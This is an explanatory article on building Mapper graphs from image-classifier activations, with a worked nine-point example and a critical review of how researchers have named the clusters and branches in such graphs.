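# Mapper Graphs of Neural Network Activations and the Reliability of Human Readings of Their Clusters

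## Activation vectors and what a reading of a cluster claims

Mapper is a method of topological data analysis, the branch of mathematics that describes the shape of data. It turns a large set of points into a graph whose nodes are overlapping clusters. Since 2019, researchers have applied it to the internal values of neural networks that classify images. They have named branches of the resulting graphs, such as "leg" and "face" in one graph and "bird" and "mammal" in another. Whether these names are right depends on what the points are and what a person claims by naming a group of them.

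### From an image to a point cloud

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. It does this through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. In a convolutional network, most layers use filters, which are small blocks of weights, perhaps three positions high and three wide. The layer slides each filter across the grid of incoming numbers, multiplies the weights by the values at each position and adds up the products. It then applies a further function to each sum. The results for one filter form a new grid, called a channel, so a layer with 512 filters has 512 channels. Each filter is as deep as the number of channels in the preceding layer.

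In *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023) define pooling as an operation that usually shrinks the grid, and the receptive field of a value as the region of the input image that affects it. Receptive fields grow with depth. A 3-by-3 filter in the first layer draws on a 3-by-3 patch of pixels, and a second 3-by-3 filter on top of it, moving one step at a time, draws on a 5-by-5 patch. The content of the layers also changes with depth. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a blog post announcing an article of the same name, gives the order for the network GoogLeNet as edges, textures, patterns, then parts of objects.

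The output of a convolutional layer is a c × n × m block of numbers, with c channels and an n by m grid of positions. Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, distinguish between slices that take one channel at all positions and slices that take all channels at one position. The second kind of slice is an activation vector, so each image gives nm activation vectors of length c.

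Suppose a layer has three channels and a 2 by 2 grid, and that in the top left corner the first channel has the value 5, the second has 2 and the third has 0. The activation vector for that corner is (5, 2, 0), a point in three-dimensional space. The other three corners give three more points.

Real layers give many more and much longer vectors. *TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019) mainly studies the image classifier InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Its activation vectors have 256 numbers in layer 3a, 480 in 3b and 512 in 4a. Layer 4c has a 14 by 14 grid, so it gives 196 vectors per image, or 58.8 million for 300,000 images. Rathore and colleagues kept one vector per image, chosen at random away from the edges of the grid, which left 300,000 points for each layer. Such a collection of activation vectors from one layer is the point cloud.

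Other samples give different point clouds. Purvine and colleagues tried both the random choice and keeping every position. They also separated each image's foreground from its background automatically, then selected the positions whose receptive fields contained the most foreground pixels or the most background pixels. A background sample from photographs of dogs will consist largely of activation vectors from lawns, floors and sofas.

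Each point in the cloud represents one position in one image, but a person inspecting a cluster usually looks at whole photographs. TopoAct, Rathore and colleagues' browsing tool, displays the three most frequent classes in a cluster and up to five example images for each. A user who sees dogs in all fifteen images does not yet know whether the vectors came from the parts that show the dogs.

### Pictures made from vectors

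An activation vector is a list of several hundred numbers without units, and nobody can read it directly. Feature visualization converts it into a picture. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the basic procedure, which starts by running an image of random noise through the network. Calculus then gives the small change to each pixel that would bring the activations closer to a chosen target. After many such changes, the image produces the target strongly.

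Without constraints, the procedure tends to produce high-frequency patterns that activate the network but mean nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add constraints, for example by shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the network after these changes can grow.

For whole activation vectors, Rathore and colleagues took the target formula from earlier work. If v is the vector to be pictured and h is the vector that the current image produces at the chosen position, the procedure maximizes

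(h · v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)^n.

This equals the dot product of h and v multiplied by the n-th power of the cosine of the angle between them. The extra factor matters because a long h can have a large dot product with v while pointing well away from it.

Rathore and colleagues applied the same procedure to the average of all vectors in a cluster, which gives one averaged activation image per node of the graph. They warn that the results can be abstract and hard to interpret. Averaging adds another difficulty, because the mean of some vectors from dogs and some from lawns may not be close to any vector the network produced.

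Olah and colleagues see an advantage in synthesized images over photographs. A photograph contains everything that was in front of the camera, while optimization adds what drives the activation, which helps separate causes from things that merely accompany them. Their article also shows that a synthesized image can mislead. The simplest visualization of one unit in layer 4a had eyes and downward curves, and a viewer might well conclude that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several different images for the same unit, some had no eyes and one curved upward. Photographs that activated the unit suggested that fur texture was the main trigger, and one of them showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Experiments are needed to find out how well people in general read these images.

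### Flattening the cloud

Before Mapper, people usually viewed a whole set of activation vectors by projecting it into two dimensions. The two most widely used algorithms for this are t-SNE, from 2008, and UMAP, from 2018.

t-SNE first converts distances into affinities. For a point x_i, the affinity of another point x_j is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_j − x_i‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−‖x_k − x_i‖² / 2σ_i²),

where the sum runs over all points other than x_i. The width σ_i differs from point to point. The algorithm sets it from a parameter, the perplexity, which is roughly a guess at how many close neighbours each point has. It then defines similar affinities for points on the page and moves those points until the two sets of affinities match as closely as it can make them. UMAP, in the short description by Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, links each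 point to its nearest neighbours and looks for a flat layout whose neighbour graph resembles the original one.

The best-known use of these layouts for image classifiers is the activation atlas. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) collected one million activation vectors from InceptionV1, one per image, and flattened them with UMAP or t-SNE. They drew a grid over the layout, averaged the vectors in each cell and ran feature visualization on the averages. The atlas of layer 4c has regions that look like animal heads, fur, legs, bare ground, water, text and people. Carter and colleagues also traced paths across the atlas, such as one from water over beach to rocky cliffs, but cautioned that they had drawn these paths after the fact on the flat layout and did not know how they run in the original space.

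Caution is warranted because t-SNE can show clusters in data that has none. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) drew 500 points at random from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions, and t-SNE with a perplexity of 2 arranged them in distinct clumps. They also found that the relative sizes of clusters in a t-SNE plot are uninformative and that the distances between them may be too.

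Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, traced part of the problem to the formula above. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies each exponential in the numerator and denominator by exp(−C / 2σ_i²), so the factor cancels. For example, if squared distances are 1 within clusters and 4 between them, points in different clusters are twice as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 100 changes the squared distances to 101 and 104, which reduces the difference in distance to about 1.5 per cent, but both datasets have exactly the same possible t-SNE plots.

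The weakened dataset keeps the order of every point's neighbours, so a plot can correctly show which points are nearest to each other without showing how strong the clustering is. The groups could be far apart or barely distinguishable. In a separate test, Bergam and colleagues added a single point at the centre of two high-dimensional clusters, and the two groups disappeared from the plot.

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, proved a limit on all flat layouts. For nearly all ways n points can be neighbours, a layout that keeps neighbours close and other points apart needs a number of dimensions that grows with the logarithm of n. The proof counts all possible neighbour graphs, and those of a trained network may be easier to lay out than most. However, they also obtained logarithmic growth for typical graphs with built-in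 clusters.

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, together with earlier comparisons of the methods, and judged t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but unsuitable for comparing distances, densities or the separation of classes. Their judgement on outliers seems to conflict with a proof by Bergam and colleagues that t-SNE cannot place one point far from all the rest. Rerunning the algorithm is only a partial check. According to *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), clusters change from run to run on some datasets, while on others the layout is extremely stable but fits noise.

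Rathore and colleagues present Mapper as a way to avoid the flattening, because it clusters the original vectors. This removes one source of error, but Mapper still has settings, and people still choose among its outputs. Carter and colleagues describe making a similar choice. They tried several clustering algorithms in place of the flat grid, including the one that Rathore and colleagues later used inside Mapper, and preferred the grid partly because the clustering gave images that were subjectively worse and less interpretable. Choosing the more readable images is sensible for a display, but it doesn't test whether the groups exist.

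### Three claims in one reading

Suppose a cluster contains 400 activation vectors, each from a different photograph that shows both a dog and grass. A researcher looks at some of the photographs and labels the node "dog". If the label is meant to describe the network, the researcher is making three claims, and each can be false even if the others are true.

The existence claim is that the grouping is present in the activations. It would be false if the 400 vectors formed a group only under one setting of the clustering step, so that a slightly larger neighbour distance merged them with the vectors for cats, sheep and footballers.

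Even if the group survives every reasonable setting, the meaning claim, that "dog" is what its members share, may still be wrong. All the photographs contain both a dog and grass, so they can't be used to tell which name is right. New images of dogs on carpets and of lawns without dogs can be used to test this. If the lawns fall into the cluster and the dogs on carpets do not, the right name was "grass". A third property, such as outdoor daylight, might fit better than either.

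The use claim is that the network relies on the property when it computes its answer. Even a real cluster with the correct name does not show this. The layer may carry information about grass that later layers do not use, while the network recognizes the dogs by other features in the same layer. To test the use claim, a researcher has to change the image or the activations and observe the output.

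The claims also have no order in which each one requires the one before it. A cluster that is only an artifact of the settings can consist entirely of dog photographs, since any selection of photographs may have something in common. A network may also rely heavily on fur even if its activations form no separate cluster for it.

Different kinds of evidence therefore answer different parts of a reading.

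| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Case reports, in which a person describes the examples in a node or branch | Nothing by itself; it supplies the reading | All three claims |
| Class labels | Meaning, if the property is a class; to some extent existence, if the construction did not use the labels | Properties without a label, such as grass; use |
| Stability theory, resampling and null models | Existence | Meaning and use |
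| Experiments on human readers | How often people arrive at a correct name | Whether a particular cluster exists; use |
| Expert and automated checks of a description | Meaning | Errors that reader and checker share; use |
| Interventions on images or activations | Use | Whether the cluster exists as drawn |

Carter and colleagues ran an early test of the last kind. Their comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark" contained a visualization that looked like the red stitching of a baseball and also like a shark's teeth and inner mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale, the network's top prediction changed to "great white shark". They then tested ten such patches on 1,000 training images of the class in question. The patches changed the prediction to the intended class in about two out of five images, and in about half when the researchers could pick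 the best corner and size for each image. They also tested patches of random noise, to check that the chosen patches did more than cover the animal.

This is evidence about use, since changing the image changed the output in the direction the researchers had predicted from the atlas. The evidence is limited, because Carter and colleagues tested one network, selected their examples by hand and reported that many visualizations yield no effective patch. They also intervened on the photograph, and adding a baseball changes many activations at once, so the result does not show that the group of vectors that prompted the experiment was responsible.

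## How a Mapper graph is built, with a worked example

Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson (2007) introduced Mapper in *Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets* and described its basic idea as partial clustering. Mapper cuts the data into overlapping slices, clusters each slice separately and records which clusters have points in common. The user chooses how to slice, how much the slices overlap and how to cluster. Each of these choices can create or remove a branch, so a group of activation vectors in the graph may not exist independently of the settings.

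### Lens, cover, clusters and nerve

The user first chooses a lens, a function that gives every point one number. Singh and colleagues call it a filter. The number can be a measured quantity, such as a patient's temperature, or a geometric one, such as how densely other points surround that point.

The user then covers the range of the lens with overlapping intervals. To specify a regular cover, the user chooses the length of the intervals and the percentage by which neighbouring intervals overlap. For a range from 0 to 2, a length of 1 and an overlap of two thirds, Singh and colleagues give the intervals [0, 1], [0.33, 1.33], [0.66, 1.66] and [1, 2]. All points whose lens values lie in one interval form a slice of the data, so a point with the value 0.5 belongs to two slices.

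Next, a clustering algorithm divides each slice into clusters using the distances between points in the original space, so two points with the same lens value can end up in different clusters. Skycak, in *Intuiting the Mapper Algorithm*, gives the example of two patients who both have a temperature of 101 degrees Fahrenheit, one with a bacterial infection and the other with flu. A temperature lens puts them in the same slice, and the clustering algorithm then separates them by their blood test results.

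Finally, Mapper draws one node for each cluster and an edge between any two clusters that share at least one point. If the intervals did not overlap, no two clusters could share a point, and the graph would have no edges. The graph consists of the vertices and edges of what mathematicians call the nerve of the clusters. The full nerve also has a filled triangle for every three clusters with a point common to all three, and so on for larger groups.

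Mapper is modelled on the Reeb graph, an older object defined for continuous shapes. If the shape is a pair of trousers and the lens is height, a horizontal cut through the legs gives two separate pieces, and a cut near the waist gives one. The Reeb graph shrinks each piece at each height to a single point, which leaves an upside-down Y. A finite set of points usually has at most one point at any exact height, so Mapper replaces heights with intervals and connected pieces with clusters. Sen, Singh and Tiwari (2026), in *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms*, note that Mapper converges to the Reeb graph under ideal conditions, but that finite samples, the clustering and the cover all distort the result. Theorems on Mapper's stability rely on assumptions about how the data were sampled.

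### Nine points that form a Y

A small example in two dimensions makes it possible to compare the graph with the data. The lens is the distance from the origin.

| Point | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (2, 2) | (3, 2) | (4, 2) | (5, 2) | (2, 3) | (2, 4) | (2, 5) |
| Lens value | 1.41 | 2.12 | 2.83 | 3.61 | 4.47 | 5.39 | 3.61 | 4.47 | 5.39 |

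Points a, b and c form a stem that runs diagonally away from the origin. The stem splits at c into two arms. One runs right through d, e and f, and the other runs up through g, h and i.

The cover consists of the intervals [1.4, 3.0], [2.7, 4.6] and [4.2, 5.5]. The intervals differ in length, which the method allows. The lowest slice contains a, b and c. The middle slice contains c, d, e, g and h, and the highest contains e, f, h and i.

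The clustering rule joins any two points in a slice that are at most ε apart and takes each connected group as a cluster. Let ε be 1.1. In the lowest slice, a and b are 0.71 apart, as are b and c, so all three form one cluster. In the middle slice, c is 1 away from both d and g, d is 1 away from e, and g is 1 away from h. These five points therefore form one cluster, even though e and h are more than 1.1 apart. In the highest slice, e and f form one cluster, and h and i form another.

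This gives four nodes: {a, b, c}, {c, d, e, g, h}, {e, f} and {h, i}. The stem node shares c with the middle node. The middle node shares e with one arm node and h with the other. The two arm nodes share no points, so the graph has the same Y shape as the data.

Without slicing, the same rule with ε = 1.1 would group all nine points into a single cluster, because every point connects to every other through a series of short steps. Two clusters joined by an edge aren't necessarily distinct objects in the data. The arms of the Y belong to one connected group, and the fork shows only that this group splits at high lens values.

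### Changing ε, the cover, the lens and the data

Consecutive points on each arm are 1 apart, so each arm stays connected only if ε is at least 1. In the highest slice, the closest points on opposite arms are e and h, which are √8 (about 2.83) apart. The graph is therefore a Y for every ε from 1 up to, but not including, √8.

With ε = 3, e and h join, so the highest slice becomes the single cluster {e, f, h, i} and the graph becomes a path of three nodes. With ε = 0.9, only the points in the stem stay grouped. The middle slice splits into five single points and the highest into four, so the graph has ten nodes in seven unconnected pieces.

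Replacing the three intervals with [1.4, 4.0] and [3.5, 5.5] changes the result again. The lower slice now contains a, b, c, d and g, and the upper slice contains d, e, f, g, h and i. The points d and g, where the arms begin, are 1.41 apart. At ε = 1.5 they join, so the upper slice becomes one cluster and the fork disappears. The three-interval cover still shows the fork at the same ε.

| Intervals | ε | Nodes | Shape |
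|---|---|---|---|
| [1.4, 3.0], [2.7, 4.6], [4.2, 5.5] | 0.9 | {a, b, c} and nine single points, with c, e and h each in two nodes | Seven pieces |
| The same three | 1.1 or 1.5 | {a, b, c}, {c, d, e, g, h}, {e, f}, {h, i} | Y |
| The same three | 3 | {a, b, c}, {c, d, e, g, h}, {e, f, h, i} | Path |
| [1.4, 4.0], [3.5, 5.5] | 1.1 | {a, b, c, d, g}, {d, e, f}, {g, h, i} | Two arms attached to the lowest node |
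| The same two | 1.5 | {a, b, c, d, g}, {d, e, f, g, h, i} | Two nodes, no fork |

Singh and colleagues suggest that a feature which persists over a range of resolutions is less likely to be an artifact. The Y persists over a wide range if only ε varies, since the upper limit is almost three times the lower one. It is less persistent if the cover varies too, because with two intervals the arms separate only for ε from 1 to just under 1.41. An analyst who calls a branch stable therefore needs to say which settings they varied and which they kept fixed.

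The lens matters at least as much. Singh and colleagues call the outcome "highly dependent" on it. If the lens for the nine points is the horizontal coordinate minus the vertical one, the whole stem has the value 0, one arm has the values 1, 2 and 3, and the other has −1, −2 and −3. With the intervals [−3.2, −0.8], [−1.2, 1.2] and [0.8, 3.2] and ε = 1.1, the nodes are {g, h, i}, {a, b, c, d, g} and {d, e, f}. The graph is a straight path from one arm to the other, with the whole stem inside the middle node. It represents the data correctly for that lens, but a person looking for a fork would not find one.

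Adding a single point can also change the graph. A point at (3, 3), between the arms, has a lens value of 4.24, so it belongs to both the middle and the highest slice. It is 1.41 away from both e and h. In the original three-interval cover, adding this point lowers the ε at which the arms merge from 2.83 to 1.41. With ε = 1.1, the arms remain separate, but the new point forms a third arm by itself.

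### How DBSCAN forms the clusters

Mapper accepts any clustering algorithm. Singh and colleagues used single-linkage clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups and records the distance at each merger. They looked for a gap in the histogram of these distances and stopped merging there. In the highest slice of the nine-point example, the mergers happen at distances 1, 1 and 2.83, so a histogram with enough bars has a gap before 2.83, and stopping there keeps the arms separate. Singh and colleagues reported that the method tends to find only the dense clusters when densities differ greatly, and that one can construct data on which it gives the wrong clusters.

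Rathore and colleagues and Purvine and colleagues used a different algorithm, DBSCAN, for their graphs of image classifiers. Ester, Kriegel and colleagues (1996), in *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise*, designed it to find clusters of any shape and to set aside isolated points. It has two settings, ε and minPts. For a point p in a dataset D, the neighbourhood is

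N(p) = {q in D : dist(p, q) ≤ ε},

which includes p itself. If N(p) contains at least minPts points, p is a core point. DBSCAN builds a cluster by starting from a core point and adding everything in its neighbourhood. Whenever one of the added points is also a core point, the algorithm adds that point's neighbourhood as well, and it continues until nothing new turns up. A border point is a member of the cluster without being a core point itself. DBSCAN labels any point that belongs to no cluster as noise, and in a Mapper graph such a point adds nothing to any node from that slice.

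With minPts = 1, every point is a core point, and DBSCAN reduces to the rule used for the nine points. Raising minPts to 3 while keeping ε at 1.1 leaves the clusters in the lowest and middle slices unchanged. But in the highest slice, each of the four points has only itself and one other point in its neighbourhood, so all four become noise. The Y shrinks to two nodes joined by an edge, and f and i no longer appear in the graph.

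Slicing contributes to this loss. In the full dataset, e has d and f as neighbours and would count as a core point. The highest slice does not contain d, so e has one neighbour too few to count as a core point there. Points near the edge of an interval can lose neighbours even where the data are no sparser than elsewhere.

DBSCAN applies one value of ε to all the points it receives. Ester and colleagues explain that it separates two sufficiently dense groups only if they are more than ε apart, so it may merge nearby groups of different density. To help choose ε, they proposed measuring the distance from each point to its k-th nearest neighbour and plotting these distances in descending order. Rathore and colleagues and Purvine and colleagues looked for the elbow in such a curve, where it bends from steep to flat. For the nine points and k = 2, the distances are 2, 2, 1.41, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and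 0.71. The curve flattens at 1, which is the smallest ε that gives the Y. On real activations the bend may be less clear, and this method doesn't help choose the lens or cover.

### Branches, loops and the weight of an edge

When separate chains of nodes leave the same node, each chain is a branch and the node they share is the branching node. In the Y, {c, d, e, g, h} is the branching node, and {e, f} and {h, i} are branches of one node each. The branching node contains points from both arms, so its members can look mixed even when each branch is uniform.

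Singh and colleagues tested whether Mapper would find branches that were already known. They used data from a diabetes study that had recorded six quantities for each of 145 people. Earlier researchers had projected the data into three dimensions and found a central core with two "flares". They regarded the patients in the two flares as having different diseases, adult-onset and juvenile-onset diabetes. Using density as the lens, Singh and colleagues obtained the same two flares with both three and four intervals. They also ran Mapper on points from the surfaces of animal figures. In the graph of a horse, separate branches corresponded to the legs, neck and tail, joined through the torso. These results show that Mapper can recover branches when somebody knows what to expect, but not how often it produces branches that aren't in the data.

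A loop is a closed chain of nodes. Adding five points to the nine, at (5, 3), (5, 4), (5, 5), (4, 5) and (3, 5), connects the ends of the arms and completes a square. The new points have lens values up to 7.07, so the cover needs a fourth interval, [5.3, 7.1]. With ε = 1.1, the slice for this interval is one cluster. It shares f with one arm node and i with the other, so the two branches close into a loop of four nodes. As the lens value rises, the number of clusters per slice goes from one to two and back to one. Singh and colleagues obtained a loop in the same way from a noisy circle.

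Some loops come only from the settings. In the cover with two-thirds overlap described earlier, a point with the lens value 0.8 belongs to three slices at once. If each slice places it in a cluster, all three clusters share the point, and the rule of Singh and colleagues draws an edge between every pair. The resulting triangle appears as a loop even if the data has no hole, because a graph has only edges and cannot fill the triangle in as the full nerve would. *Ball mapper* (Dłotko, 2019) describes a version of the rule that prevents such triangles by drawing edges only between clusters from consecutive slices. Sen and colleagues describe a broader problem they call "topological explosion", in which increasingly fine covers quickly produce spurious loops in data with a simple shape. A loop seen at only one setting is therefore weak evidence of a hole in the data.

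Edges also differ in strength. One shared point is enough for an edge, whether the clusters have five members or five thousand. Rathore and colleagues weight each edge by the Jaccard index, the number of points in both clusters divided by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

In the Y, the stem node and the branching node share one of seven points, so their index is 1/7, or about 0.14. The branching node shares one of six points with each arm node, so the index for each of those pairs is about 0.17. TopoAct lets users hide edges whose index is below a threshold. A threshold of 0.15 would detach the stem from the Y and leave a path of three nodes, so this display setting can also remove a fork.

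### Slicing activations by their length

Rathore and colleagues and Purvine and colleagues both used the L2 norm of each activation vector as the lens. The L2 norm is the vector's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. For example, the vector (5, 2, 0) has length √29, or about 5.39. The norm measures how strongly the layer responds at that position. It is close to zero only when every channel is close to zero, and it can be large because one channel has a very high value or because many have moderate ones.

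The norm does not depend on which channels respond. The vector (0, 2, 5) has the same length as (5, 2, 0), so the two always fall in the same slice, and only the clustering can separate them. The vector (2.5, 1, 0) has the same pattern as (5, 2, 0) at half the strength, so its length is only 2.69 and it will usually fall in another slice. If a pattern occurs at many strengths, its vectors tend to spread over several intervals and form a chain of nodes that runs from weak to strong.

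In a late layer of one network, Purvine and colleagues found that nodes with mixed class labels and lower norms lay in a central region, and that branches with single labels and higher norms led out of it.

Vector length could explain part of this arrangement. Two vectors that are both shorter than ε/2 are always less than ε apart, whatever their channels contain. Two vectors of length r whose directions differ by 60 degrees are r apart, so with ε = 10 they are neighbours if r is 8 but not if r is 12, although the angle between them is the same. With a fixed ε, weak responses are therefore more likely than strong ones to end up together in a mixed node. The size of this effect in a given layer depends on ε and the lengths of the layer's vectors. A mixed centre alone is therefore not good evidence that the network treats the classes in it as similar.

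The branches at the strong end are harder to explain this way because they require a gap between patterns. If strong vectors filled the directions between two patterns densely enough, DBSCAN would connect them step by step into one cluster.

Rathore and colleagues found that the norms of the activation vectors in each layer of InceptionV1 have a bell-shaped distribution with long tails, so intervals of equal length contain very different numbers of vectors. Some of their clusters had only a handful of members, while others had thousands and overlapped heavily with their neighbours. They warn that the three most frequent classes may not represent such large clusters well. They suggested using more and shorter intervals where the lens values are dense, so that each interval holds about the same number of vectors, but left this for future work.

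### Why position on the page carries no information

A Mapper graph is a list of nodes and a list of edges. It contains no coordinates, so a separate program has to position each node. Singh and colleagues used GraphViz. TopoAct uses a force-directed layout, which typically treats edges as springs and pushes unconnected nodes apart until the nodes stop moving.

The same graph can therefore appear in many arrangements. The Y from the nine points could have its stem at the top, its arms swapped, or both arms bent to the same side. Two nodes drawn next to each other may have no points in common. When researchers refer to a graph's left or right branch, they are only telling the reader where to look in the figure. In a t-SNE or UMAP plot, by contrast, the positions are the output of the method, although distances can still mislead.

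In TopoAct, a node's size shows how many activation vectors it contains, its colour shows their average norm, and an edge's thickness shows the Jaccard index. Colour can be essential for telling graphs apart. In the table above, the three-interval cover with ε = 3 and the two-interval cover with ε = 1.1 both give three nodes in a row, so the graphs are identical without colour. Colouring the nodes by lens value distinguishes them. In the first graph, the middle node has an intermediate value, so the row runs from weak to strong. In the second, the middle node has the lowest value, so the row is a fork whose two arms point away from each other.

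### Ball mapper

Dłotko's ball mapper is a variant that uses no lens and has one numerical setting, a radius ε. In its simplest form, the algorithm takes the first point that no ball covers yet, draws a ball of radius ε around it and repeats this until every point is covered. Each ball becomes a node, and two balls share an edge if some data point lies in both. For the nine points in alphabetical order and ε = 1.1, the centres are a, c, e and h, and the graph is again a Y. In reverse order, the centres are i, g, f, d and b. Three of these balls contain c, so the graph has a triangle in the middle and no longer looks like the data. Because of such instability, *Mapper-type algorithms for complex data and relations* (2021) advises computing both Mapper and ball mapper graphs for a range of settings and for different orders of the data. *Ball mapper* recommends the method as an addition to ordinary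 Mapper, since its graphs may be more accurate but harder to interpret.

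## What researchers have read in the graphs of image classifiers

The published readings of these graphs are case reports. A researcher builds a graph, looks at the images in some of its nodes and proposes a name for what those images have in common.

### Caged cougars and plain backgrounds

Goldfarb (2018), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks Using Topological Data Analysis*, studied VGG16, a convolutional network that Oxford's Visual Geometry Group trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to choose among 1,000 classes. Goldfarb selected 500 photographs of each of five cat breeds and five dog breeds, and recorded more than 100,000 activation values for each of the 5,000 images. The values came from the thirteenth convolutional layer and the third fully connected layer. The latter is VGG16's last layer and gives one score per class, so the network's classification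 of each image is included in the data, but only as a small part of that image's values.

Each point in this cloud therefore represents a whole image, so choosing other positions cannot separate a dog from the lawn it stands on.

Goldfarb built the graph with commercial software from Ayasdi. The lenses came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most. The distance was Euclidean, with the values normalized by their variance. The resolution, which governs the number of nodes, was 50, and the gain, which governs the number of edges, was 3. Goldfarb then coloured the nodes by how often VGG16 had classified their images correctly, from blue for poor accuracy to red for high.

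A blue cluster in the middle of the graph contained several cougars and panthers in cages, which VGG16 had labelled as chimpanzees and other apes. Goldfarb suggested that the training set contained many chimpanzees in zoos, and that the network therefore associated cages with primates. A red cluster at the top left contained close-ups of Persian cats against plain backgrounds. Goldfarb's explanation was that the network had nothing to respond to except the cat.

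The cage explanation is easy to test. If it is right, VGG16 should give ape labels to caged cats more often than to uncaged ones, and editing out the bars should remove the difference. Goldfarb instead used heat maps, which show where in an image activations are relatively high. For a caged cougar, these places were mostly on the cage. For one tiger cat they were on a wheelbarrow, and for one Egyptian cat they were on a scarf. Goldfarb called this "actual proof" that the highest activations were on other objects.

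The heat maps support that statement, but the cage explanation needs more evidence. Later layers may give a strong response little weight, so the location of the response does not establish what determined the label. Each heat map also describes only one image, so it can't show that cages are what the cluster's members share. The cluster may have formed because its members were cougars, with the cages incidental. Goldfarb does not report how many caged and uncaged cougars were inside and outside the cluster. Goldfarb proposed adding caged big cats to the training set, which would have been a good test, but did not report trying it.

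Goldfarb's longest list of named errors comes from a graph built from pixel features rather than activations. In the activation graphs, the misclassified images had gathered in a single dense area. To find several groups with different causes, Goldfarb built the pixel graph from 2,000 random images with 5,000 features each. It had roughly four areas of error, which Goldfarb described as cluttered or unusual backgrounds, shiny surfaces, chameleons that VGG16 mistook for green lizards, and shadows or faded colours.

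Each image in this second dataset also had a feature recording whether its class was problematic. A class was problematic if it appeared at least three times in the test set and VGG16 classified fewer than 40 per cent of its images correctly. This feature may have caused the problem images to group together, although one feature among 5,000 may have had little weight. Either way, the four names describe groups of images with similar pixels, not VGG16's internal values.

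### The settings of TopoAct

Rathore and colleagues studied activations at single positions in images rather than across whole images. They collected 300,000 activation vectors from InceptionV1, drawn from 300 images in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They used the L2 norm as the lens, with 70 intervals and a minPts of 5.

They also varied two other settings. The overlap between intervals was 20, 30 or 50 per cent. For ε, they either used 1,000 for every layer, an estimate based on the distances between points in the middle layer, or chose a value for each layer with the elbow method. The elbow values range from 260 in layer 5b to 1,750 in layer 4a. With six combinations of settings for each of nine layers, this gives 54 graphs.

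Rathore and colleagues also applied Mapper to ResNet-18, a network with 18 layers that they had trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The main readings from both networks are these:

| Reading | Network and layer | Intervals | Overlap | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg and face branches | InceptionV1, 4c | 70 | 30% | 1,330 |
| Wheel and tread branches | InceptionV1, 4c | 70 | 30% | 1,330 |
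| Bird and mammal branches | InceptionV1, 5a | 70 | 30% | 1,000 |
| Loop of fur, nose, ear and eye | InceptionV1, 4d | 70 | 30% | 1,000 |
| Loop of bird face, body and leg | InceptionV1, 5a | 70 | 30% | 790 |
| Horse and deer branches | ResNet-18, last layer | 40 | 20% | Not given |
| Frog and cat branches | ResNet-18, last layer | 100 | 40% | Not given |

All five readings of InceptionV1 come from graphs with 30 per cent overlap, and Rathore and colleagues do not report whether the same branches and loops appear at 20 or 50 per cent. The two readings from layer 5a also use different values of ε, so a reader cannot tell whether the bird and mammal branches still separate at ε = 790, or whether the bird loop still closes at 1,000. The ResNet-18 readings have the same limitation, because each pair of branches comes from a different cover of the same layer.

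### The leg and face branches

The branching node in this case contains 381 of the 300,000 activation vectors, or about 0.13 per cent. Its three most frequent classes are rugby ball, Indian elephant and wig, which at first look random.

One branch from this node leads to clusters whose most frequent classes are dog breeds and horses. The averaged activation images of these clusters looked to Rathore and colleagues like an animal's leg. The other branch leads to clusters whose averaged images resemble distorted human faces. The class names in this branch do not suggest faces, but when Rathore and colleagues looked at the example photographs, they found people in all of the top classes, mostly in close-ups of faces.

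Rathore and colleagues then returned to the branching node with these two names in mind. Its photographs of rugby players and elephants show legs and faces, and its photographs of wigs show human faces. The researchers concluded that the activations divide at this node into leg features and face features.

The first branch contains dogs and horses and the second contains people, so the names "animal" and "human", or "fur" and "skin", would fit the same observations. The elephants fit the published reading poorly, because the second branch seemed to show human faces in particular. Only the synthesized images point to legs, and the photographs cannot settle the matter because most pictures of a horse's legs also show the rest of the horse.

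To decide between these names, a researcher could collect new activation vectors from positions that show footballers' legs and from positions that show horses' heads. If "leg" is right, the vectors from the footballers' legs should join the first branch and those from the horses' heads should not. If "animal" is right, the reverse should happen.

Rathore and colleagues used this case to compare Mapper with flat layouts. They marked the activation vectors from the leg and face nodes in a t-SNE plot with a perplexity of 50 and in a UMAP plot with 20 nearest neighbours. The marked vectors were scattered over both plots, and neither showed a fork. They present this as an advantage of Mapper.

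The scatter could also be evidence against the branches. t-SNE and UMAP are comparatively good at keeping near neighbours together, so if the vectors in a branch were each other's nearest neighbours in the whole cloud, many of them should have stayed together in the layouts. Either both layouts failed to do this, or most of the vectors have closer neighbours outside the branch. The second is possible because Mapper clusters each slice separately, and a vector's nearest neighbours may differ slightly in length and so fall outside its slice.

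Rathore and colleagues also made the comparison in only one direction. They started with a fork in a Mapper graph and looked for it in the plots, but did not start with a group in a plot and look for it in the Mapper graph. The reverse search might have made the flat layout seem the better method. They also checked the fork with PCA, and they warn that users may adjust the settings until they see what they want to see.

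### Other branches and loops in InceptionV1

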